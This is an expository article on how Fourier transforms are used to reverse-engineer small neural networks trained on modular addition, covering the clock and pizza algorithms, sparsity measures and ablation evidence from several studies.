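# Fourier analysis as a tool for reverse-engineering what neural networks compute

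## What a Fourier transform can show about a trained network

Fourier analysis rewrites a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It is standard in the study of sound, images and radio signals, where a few frequencies often account for most of a long recording. In the 2020s, researchers in mechanistic interpretability began to apply it to trained neural networks. They try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

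Fourier analysis has had its clearest successes on small networks that learn modular addition, which is simple arithmetic with remainders. Many of these networks store numbers as waves. The waves are hard to see in the raw weights because several overlap in the same row of a matrix, but a Fourier transform separates them. How well the separated waves support an analyst's conclusion depends on the conclusion and on which values the analyst transformed.

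### Modular addition and the networks that learn it

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, p is 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe this as wrapping numbers around a circle, so that the count returns to 0 after p − 1. Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so a p × p table holds every answer.

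The input to a network contains none of this geometry. Each number is given as a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing to mark 5 as a neighbour of 6. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) chose abstract symbols for this reason. They compared the learning problem to a Sudoku because the network is given part of the table and has to fill in the blanks.

Their paper also introduced the term grokking, for generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 optimization steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

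Most of the networks in this literature have the same few parts. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with p = 113, and the sizes below come from that network.

- **One-hot input.** The number a enters as a list of 113 entries, all of them 0 except for a 1 in the position that belongs to a.
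- **Embedding.** A matrix turns the one-hot list into a vector of 128 numbers. Since the list holds a single 1, the multiplication merely picks out one column of the matrix. The embedding is therefore a dictionary with 113 entries, which training fills in.
- **Attention.** The full input is the sequence "a b =", and the network gives its answer at the "=" sign. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe attention heads as components that move information from one token to another. Here each of four heads forms a weighted average of vectors derived from a and b and adds it in at the "=". The weights themselves vary with a and b, so the result can contain products of a quantity from one input and a quantity from the other.
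- **ReLU neurons.** Each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise.
- **Logits.** A last set of weights turns the 512 neuron outputs into 113 scores, the logits, one for each possible answer. A further formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the answer with the highest score wins.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a still simpler design that leaves out attention. They add the vectors for the two inputs, feed the sum to a single layer of neurons and read off the logits.

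### The discrete Fourier transform

Take a list of n numbers f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1). For every whole number k from 0 to n − 1, compute two sums over all positions t in the list:

A(k) = Σ f(t) · cos(2πkt/n)

B(k) = Σ f(t) · sin(2πkt/n)

Each of them measures how well the list matches a wave that completes k full cycles over the n positions. The number k is the frequency, and n/k, the length of one cycle, is the period. Mathematicians usually pack the two sums into one complex number, as Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, do:

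F(k) = Σ f(t) · e^(−2πikt/n) = A(k) − i·B(k)

This is the discrete Fourier transform, or DFT. The amplitude at frequency k is the size of F(k), √(A(k)² + B(k)²). The power is the square of the amplitude. The angle of F(k) is the phase, which determines where in its cycle the wave starts. The amplitudes at all frequencies make up the spectrum.

A small case can be done by hand. Let the list be 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, so that n = 8. At k = 2 the cosine wave takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, which is the list itself. Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. At k = 1 only positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 matter, because the list is 0 elsewhere. The cosine there is 1, 0, −1, 0 and the list is 1, −1, 1, −1, so the products are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and they cancel. The remaining frequencies work the same way:

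| Frequency k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine sum A(k) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sine sum B(k) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplitude | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The second peak, at 6, adds no information, because a cosine with six cycles in eight steps has the same values at whole-number positions as one with two cycles. For any list of n real numbers, the amplitudes at k and n − k are equal, so 113 points give 56 distinct frequencies, plus the constant term at k = 0.

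Now move the list one place to the right: 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1. At k = 2 the cosine sum drops to 0 and the sine sum rises to 4. The amplitude is still 4, while the phase has moved by a quarter of a cycle. This holds in general. Sliding a list around its circle leaves every amplitude alone and turns each F(k) through a fixed angle. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives this property as the reason why modular addition suits Fourier analysis so well. Adding c to every number modulo p is a slide around the circle, and on each wave the slide acts as a rotation. In school trigonometry, with w = 2πk/p, the same fact reads

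cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

so a network that holds the waves of a and of b can reach the wave of their sum by multiplying and subtracting. The clock algorithm works this way.

Adding up all the waves from a DFT with their amplitudes and phases, and dividing by n, returns the original list exactly. Any list can be decomposed into waves this way, including the weights of an untrained network, so the decomposition can be a discovery only if very few waves suffice. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, by contrast, has amplitude 1 at all eight frequencies. Because a single isolated entry spreads over the whole spectrum, Nanda and colleagues expected a network that had memorized its table entry by entry to look spread out in Fourier terms.

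The word "spectral" can cause confusion because it has two meanings in this field. It can refer to decomposition into frequencies, which is the subject here, along with its generalizations to operations other than addition. It can also describe methods based on the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in particular directions. Elhage and colleagues use "spectrum" in this second sense when they report how few directions a language model's embeddings mostly occupy.

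### Measuring how sparse a spectrum is

A spectrum is sparse when a few frequencies hold nearly all of its strength. To put a number on this, Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists know as a measure of unequal wealth. Sort the N amplitudes from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N, and let T be their total. Then

G = 1 − 2 · Σ (c_j / T) · (N − j + ½) / N

where j runs from 1 to N. If all amplitudes are equal, G is 0. If one frequency holds everything, G is 1 − 1/N, close to 1 for long lists. In the worked example two amplitudes of 4 stand beside six zeros, and G comes to 0.75. A case from a real network appears in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which reports 0.071 for an embedding whose energy is spread evenly and 0.579 for the same embedding after a change of basis that gathers the energy into four peaks.

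Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements. Three of these are that the score must fall when strength shifts from a large coefficient to a small one, stay the same when every coefficient is multiplied by the same constant, and rise when zeros are appended. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. He et al. use a different measure, the inverse participation ratio, usually defined as the sum of the fourth powers of the amplitudes divided by the square of the sum of their squares. For the worked example it equals ½, the reciprocal of the number of equal peaks.

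Both scores depend only on the sizes of the coefficients, not on their phases or on which frequencies they belong to. Two networks that rely on entirely different frequencies can therefore have the same Gini coefficient. A high score is a reason to look more closely at the peaks.

### Where an analyst can apply the transform

Analysts most often start with the embedding. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding matrix has 128 rows of 113 numbers, one number per token. The analyst takes the Fourier transform of each row along the token index, then combines the 128 amplitudes at each frequency by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a single spectrum for the whole embedding. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, do the same with the tokens for 0 to 999 in language models. They define a Fourier spike as a visible peak in power relative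 to neighbouring frequencies. A spike at period 10, for instance, is at k = 100, because 1,000 numbers contain 100 cycles of length 10.

A DFT needs an ordered list, but the tokens have no inherent order, so the analyst has to choose one, which is easy to overlook. Here the analyst uses 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on because that order fits addition. Other operations may require a different order, or a different transform, before any peak appears.

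The same method works on weights further inside the network wherever one side of a matrix corresponds to the numbers from 0 to p − 1. In the design without attention, with one-hot inputs, each neuron has a list of p input weights and a list of p output weights. He and colleagues transformed both lists for every neuron in a network with p = 23 and 512 neurons, and found that each neuron's two lists followed an almost perfect cosine at one frequency.

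Neuron activations need a transform in two dimensions, since a neuron's output depends on both inputs. Running through all pairs (a, b) gives a p × p grid, and the two-dimensional DFT assigns a strength to every pair of frequencies (k, l), one for a and one for b:

F(k, l) = Σ f(a, b) · e^(−2πi(ka + lb)/p)

The position of nonzero amplitudes on this grid of frequencies shows how a quantity depends on a and b. A quantity that varies with a alone has nonzero amplitudes only where l = 0. One that depends only on the sum a + b modulo p has them only where k = l, and one that depends only on the difference a − b has them only where l = p − k. The last two cases are easy to confuse when an analyst uses products of sines and cosines instead of complex numbers. The formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a − b)) contain the same two products and differ only in the sign between them, so a plot of amplitudes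 alone would look identical for both.

The logits form the largest array, with 113 scores for each of 12,769 input pairs. Nanda and colleagues applied the two-dimensional DFT over the inputs and combined the amplitudes across the 113 outputs. They then set chosen frequencies to zero, transformed back and measured the network's error again. This method, called ablation, removes part of a computation to see whether behaviour depends on it. It gives evidence about whether the network uses the waves it contains, which a spectrum alone cannot establish. A frequency that the output depends on is called a key frequency.

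### Function, representation and algorithm

An analyst who has found a few clean peaks may make one of three claims about what they have recovered. The weakest is about the function the network computes, meaning which output goes with which input. For modular addition, this claim can be checked by comparing the network's outputs with the p × p table of answers, without examining its internals. This check can't distinguish a network that memorized the table from one that found a rule, because both compute the same function on it.

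A stronger claim concerns the representation, or how the network encodes its inputs or intermediate results as vectors; for example, "This embedding places the numbers on a circle." The strongest concerns the algorithm, the steps that turn one representation into the next to produce the answer. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) make a similar distinction. They use "semantic interpretation" for the study of what a network represents and "algorithmic interpretation" for the study of the operations it performs on those representations. They build on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of an information-processing system: its goal, its representations and algorithms, and its physical machinery.

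In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that function and representation can vary independently in a simple class of networks. These networks have two layers and no non-linear step, so the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the hidden vectors W₁x but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. This allows so much freedom that they could arrange the hidden vectors of a working network in the outline of an elephant. The same representation can also serve different functions.

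This freedom has a limit. Braun and colleagues found that, among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determines how similar any two hidden vectors are. Networks for modular addition usually train with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, so their circles and waves are probably less arbitrary than this freedom would suggest. The proof covers only linear networks, and the evidence for non-linear ones comes from simulations.

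A Fourier spectrum provides its strongest evidence about how a network represents information, but even that evidence can mislead. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can recover a number's remainder modulo T from its embedding only if the spectrum has a spike at period T. They also proved that a spike is not enough, because other variation in the embeddings can obscure the periodic part.

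Knowing how a network represents its inputs is not enough to identify the algorithm it uses. McCracken and colleagues describe two circuits for modular addition that start from the same circular embeddings. One adds the angles of the two points, and the other averages the points. The spectrum of the embedding cannot distinguish these circuits, because *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) locates the difference in what happens to the embeddings after attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) concludes that, for its image-generating networks, finding periodicity somewhere in the network is not enough, and an analyst should look for product terms that combine a factor from a with a factor from b. *Representation biases* (2025), which discusses the gap between representation and algorithm in neuroscience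 and machine learning, mentions a pragmatic standard under which an activity pattern counts as a representation if it can be decoded reliably and has causal effects on behaviour.

The third claim, that Fourier analysis recovers the algorithm, is the one tested below. It is ambiguous because what counts as "the same algorithm" depends on the level of detail. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of linked points, which a programmer can write with a linked list or with a queue. The two versions compile to different code but follow the same strategy. They argue that the two circuits for modular addition, which earlier work counted as different algorithms, are likewise two versions of one more abstract procedure.

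## Dissecting one transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues were the first to argue in detail that an analyst can use a Fourier transform to find a network's algorithm. Most of their evidence comes from one transformer, described above. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with the weight decay parameter set to 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the test pairs after around 10,000 epochs.

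Most of their tests measure the loss, which for a single question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of 4.73. The trained network's average loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer.

Two checks made the network simpler to study. The "=" position gives less than half a percent of its attention to itself, so each head in effect averages over a and b alone. Another connection bypasses the 512 neurons, known together as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Removing it left accuracy unchanged, although the loss rose three- to fourfold from its tiny starting value. Without this connection, the logits depend on the neurons through a single matrix of 113 × 512 weights, the neuron-logit map.

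### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network runs a procedure they called Fourier multiplication. Most later papers call it the clock algorithm, a name from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. With w = 2πk/p for a frequency k, it has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each pair of numbers is a point on a circle.
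2. Attention and the MLP combine the two points into the point for the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer c, the neuron-logit map computes a score that is highest when c is the right answer:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

4. The network does all this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. The total is the logit for c.

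Only step 2 requires the network to multiply two quantities that both vary with the input. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so training can store them as weights. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because a + b and a + b − p fall on the same point of the circle.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, and the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 at (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives

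cos(9w) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for the number 2. Step 3 then compares this point with the point for every candidate. Repeating the calculation at frequencies 2 and 3 produces the other rows of the table.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
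| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 come fairly close with 0.62. Every frequency peaks at 2, while the high scores for wrong answers fall in different places and cancel when the scores are added.

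With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and one that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994. Adding frequency 35 rules out the answer that is wrong by 8, which scores −0.990 there, but the one that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.961. Frequency 52 gives that answer a negative score, which lowers its total. Adding all 56 frequencies would bring every wrong answer to −0.5, as in the example, but the trained network uses only five.

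### Periodic structure throughout the network

As a first line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues found waves in every part of the network they examined. Six frequencies have a noticeable amplitude in the embedding. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) recur in later parts of the network and are its key frequencies. The sixth plays no significant part after the embedding, so an analyst who looked only at the embedding spectrum would have counted one key frequency too many.

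Across all pairs (a, b), the first head's attention to a repeats with frequency 35, and the first neuron's output repeats with frequency 42. The logits are even more regular, with only 20 large components among the 12,769 in their two-dimensional Fourier transform. These 20 are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five key frequencies.

This regularity is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it narrowed the search to five frequencies. But other procedures that start from numbers on a circle could produce the same peaks.

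### From the neurons to the answer

The second line of evidence concerns steps 3 and 4. If the clock account is right, the neuron-logit matrix should contain little besides cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the five key frequencies. Each of these ten patterns is paired with a direction in the space of neuron activations (a weighted sum of the 512 neurons). Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from these ten pairs alone, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the original. The matrix therefore has a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113.

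They then computed the ten weighted sums for every input pair, to see what the output weights receive from the neurons. For the cosine at frequency 14 the result was, to a good approximation,

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

which is close to 44.1·cos(w(a + b)). The minus sign and the near-equality of the two coefficients are what the formula for the sum requires. A single wave of a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten sums. Variance explained, as this figure is called, is the share of a quantity's variation that a formula reproduces.

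The same method works on all of the roughly 1.4 million logits together. Under the clock algorithm, they should follow a weighted sum of five cosines, cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each key frequency w. With fitted weights, this sum explained 95% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Five of the 56 frequencies are enough to describe the logits, and the same five stand out in the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons. This is more informative than finding waves of a + b − c in the logits, which would be unsurprising because the logits of any network that adds correctly depend heavily on that quantity.

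### Inside the neurons and attention heads

For their third line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's output by a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of a and b at one key frequency, which means a sum of a constant, single waves and products of two waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The weights leading out of these neurons follow the same frequencies. For example, the 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 contribute to the logits almost entirely through cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency. The network therefore handles its frequencies largely in separate groups of neurons, which is why the Fourier transform of a single neuron is so easy to read.

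The attention heads provide one of the two places where multiplication could happen. Let A be the share of attention a head pays to a, so that b gets 1 − A. The head outputs

A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b)

where v(a) and v(b) are vectors derived from the two inputs. In all four heads A is close to 0.5 plus the difference between a wave of a and the same wave of b, a formula that explains about 98% to 99% of its variance. If v(a) and v(b) also contain waves at that frequency, the output contains products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb).

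Two of the heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have attention patterns at frequency 42 with opposite signs, and they pass on nearly identical vectors containing all five frequencies. Their patterns add up to 1 for every input, so the products cancel and the waves of a and b go through without being multiplied. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

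Attention normally includes a softmax, which is nonlinear and could have complicated this account. Over two tokens, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve, and a straight line explained 97.5% of its variance. Replacing the curve with this line lowered the network's loss slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

### Removing and keeping frequencies

The fits so far describe only what the network contains, so the fourth line of evidence comes from ablations. In the most direct one, Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five key frequencies, but removing any other frequency did no harm. The table lists the ablations that act on many components at once.

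| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves of a + b at key frequencies in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions of neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten key directions of neuron activations | 5.27 |

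The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the network without the ten key directions has a higher loss than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer equal probability. Nothing else the neurons encode, then, helps it find the answer. The row above shows that those ten directions are enough, since the network does better with them alone than when intact.

Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits cuts the loss by 70%, but the improvement is small in absolute terms because the loss was already negligible, and accuracy was already at its maximum. The discarded components are probably noise, perhaps left over from the earlier phase in which the network memorized its training pairs.

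Later studies often follow the same two steps, finding candidate frequencies in a spectrum and then testing them with ablations. Here, five frequencies stood out in the spectrum, and the ablations confirmed that the answers depend on them and on practically nothing else. The ablations also confirmed that waves of a + b at these frequencies, once present in the neurons, are enough to produce the right answers. None of these interventions shows how the waves got there.

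### What the dissection left open

That gap is in step 2. Attention forms the products at frequencies 35 and 52, leaving the neurons to form those at 14, 41 and 42. But a ReLU neuron only clips a weighted sum at 0, so it cannot multiply two numbers. A degree-2 polynomial describes the output well, but it was fitted after the fact, and there is no explanation for why hundreds of clipped sums should add up to clean products.

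*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the earlier work found simple descriptions of what enters and leaves the MLP but treated the layer itself as a black box. It then explains the MLP in a related kind of transformer that uses the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* raises a more basic challenge, disputing that networks with ordinary trainable attention use the clock algorithm at all.

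The analysis also has two smaller gaps, since the 85% threshold leaves out 79 neurons and the five cosines miss 5% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which seems a fair description for the embedding, the readout and the final sum. For the multiplication in the middle, they showed that the network produces the result the clock algorithm predicts, but not that it computes this result in the same way.

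### The same pattern in other networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks to check that the first result wasn't a fluke. Four more training runs with different random starting weights produced networks with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies varied between runs, with 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it. Nanda and colleagues also found variants of the same structure in two-layer transformers, in transformers trained with moduli of 53 and 109, and in transformers trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs.

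The fit varies between networks. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, and the predicted cosines explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits, even though it answered more than 99.95% of questions correctly. Other networks were trained without weight decay, using dropout instead, which switches off random neurons during training. Their embeddings had Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay, so an analyst who looked only at the embedding might have concluded that they did not use waves. But in the networks that switched off half of their neurons at a time, the cosines still explained 86% to 89% of the variance in the logits.

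The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its design. In the network without attention that He and colleagues studied, the single-frequency neurons together cover all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. McCracken and colleagues note that in earlier work, networks with one layer of neurons and no attention also used every frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. When a network uses every frequency, a spectrum that combines all its neurons has no gaps, and the sparse structure shows only in each neuron's own transform.

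#### A recurrent network

Recurrent networks process a sequence one token at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. They have no attention, the component most obviously suited to multiplication. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113, again with 30% of the pairs. It had a hidden state of 256 numbers and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. It generalized after about 4,000 epochs.

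The embedding, the hidden states and the output weights were all sparse, with the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Rangamani also measured how many independent directions each matrix needs for the network to keep its perfect accuracy. The embedding, the input weights and the output weights each needed 12, and the matrix that updates the hidden state needed 32. Twelve is two for each frequency, one for the sine and one for the cosine. In the output weights, the 12 directions formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, but the other matrices mixed frequencies within a direction.

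Ablation showed considerable redundancy. Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, and removing two still left it at 100%. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five, and 0.885% with all six, which is chance level (1 in 113). This is compatible with the transformer result, where every key frequency mattered, because Nanda and colleagues measured loss and Rangamani measured accuracy. Loss rises when a network becomes less certain of the correct answer, even if it still ranks that answer first.

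Rangamani then tested whether the last hidden state contains the waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the fitted waves were off by less than 2% at every frequency. He calls the result a complete description of how the network solves the task. But it has the same gap as the transformer study, because the fit shows that the waves are present, but not how two passes through tanh produce them. In repeat runs with 30% to 70% of the pairs, the networks used six to eight frequencies, and the number of directions in the embedding, input and output weights was always twice the number of frequencies.

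#### A network that draws the answer

In April 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* examined modular addition in a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives images of two handwritten letters and must draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. The training set contained 90% of the pairs. The researchers put (a, b) and (b, a) either both in the training set or both in the test set, so that the model could not answer a test question by swapping the order of a training question.

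In the simplest version, each number has one fixed image, and the model has a single attention layer followed by an MLP. The attention weights and the vectors they act on were concentrated at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the MLP, waves of a or b alone had largely disappeared, and products of a wave of a with a wave of b dominated. The attention layer is the only non-linear step before the MLP, so it must do the multiplication, as two heads do in the transformer that adds modulo 113.

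A model that draws its answer has no logits, so it has no neuron-logit map. To find the directions that encode an answer, the researchers gave the model the correct image in the place where it normally draws and recorded its activations. Along these directions, the products had the signs and nearly equal coefficients of the addition formulas, and waves of a + b explained 87% to 96% of the variance. The embedding, however, was not concentrated on the four frequencies. The evidence for this version comes from fits and projections, without an ablation of the frequencies, so it supports the claim that the model forms waves of a + b more firmly than the claim that the drawing depends on them.

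A harder version used 256 different handwritten images for each number. The single-layer model failed to generalize until the researchers added another MLP before the attention layer. This MLP sorted the images by number, and the model then reached about 94% accuracy. Five frequencies stood out early in the drawing process and faded as the letter became legible. To see when the model does its arithmetic, the researchers replaced the half-finished drawing with a noisy image of a wrong letter and let the process continue. The model could correct the mistake if the replacement came in an early step, but not in a later one. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which correction failed was close to the step at which the frequencies dispersed most abruptly (R² = 0.84).

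This comes closer to linking the waves with behaviour, although the intervention changed the image rather than the frequencies themselves. The timing also depends on how the model is set up. In a simplified version of the task, models trained to predict the noise or the direction of change, instead of the clean data, lost the ability to correct mistakes at around step 35 of 50, whereas by the frequency measure the change came within the first three steps.

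## Networks with the same spectrum that compute the sum differently

Zhong and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, each on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, and concluded that the two networks compute the sum differently. One had ordinary trainable attention, like the transformer that adds modulo 113. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always received the same weight. This network can only add vectors derived from a and b before they reach the ReLU neurons, so its attention cannot multiply a wave of a by a wave of b.

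Both networks placed the numbers on circles. To check this, Zhong and colleagues took the directions in which the embeddings vary most (the principal components) and computed the Fourier transform of each one. In both networks, about 99.8% of the strength of the first four components lay at one frequency per component. These spectra alone would give an analyst no reason to suspect that the two networks use different algorithms.

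### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues named the second network's procedure the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. With w = 2πk/p as before, school trigonometry gives the midpoint as

½ · (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The first factor depends only on the difference between the inputs and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. The second factor is a direction, at half the angle for a + b.

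Halving the angle creates an ambiguity, because the sums a + b and a + b − p have the same remainder but half their angles can differ by half a turn. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, some on one side and some on the other. The region nearest to each line consists of two opposite slices, hence the name. For example, when p = 7 and the answer is 2, the pair 1 and 1 has its midpoint at 51° on the edge of the circle, while 3 and 6 have theirs at 231°, close to the centre. Doubling either angle gives 103°, the position of the number 2.

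To double the angle, the network needs absolute values but no products of the inputs. For any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t)

with an error of at most 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, because |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Comparing the result with the point for each candidate c, as in the last step of the clock algorithm, gives the pizza logit:

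|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock logit is the second factor alone. The first factor shrinks all the scores together as the inputs move apart on the circle, without changing which candidate scores highest. When the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and every score is 0. On a 12-hour clock this happens for 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, whose sums are 8, 10 and 12. All three pairs have the same midpoint, so no later step can recover the answer. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but with p = 59 the pairs closest to opposite have a midpoint less than 3% of the way from the centre to the edge.

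Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The table gives the pizza score of the correct answer for every pair that adds to 2 modulo 7. The clock score would be 1 in every cell.

| Pair | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
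| Frequency 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

### Telling the two networks apart

Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to a single circle by keeping only two principal components. In the network with constant attention, accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, and to 32.8% overall. With three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%. In the network with trainable attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b, and with three circles the network answered every pair correctly.

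They then compared the logits of the constant-attention network with both formulas, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in all 205,379 logits, and the clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in logits that followed the pizza formula exactly. Its lower figure here is therefore not evidence that the network partly uses the clock.

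A second test compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. Each gradient gives how much the logit would change if each number in that embedding rose slightly. In a network that adds the embeddings first, the same small change to either one has the same effect, so the gradients match. In a clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b, so the gradients generally differ. Zhong and colleagues defined gradient symmetry as the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. It was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the other. The first figure is unsurprising because constant attention makes the network treat its inputs almost identically. The measure is more informative for networks whose design allows both algorithms.

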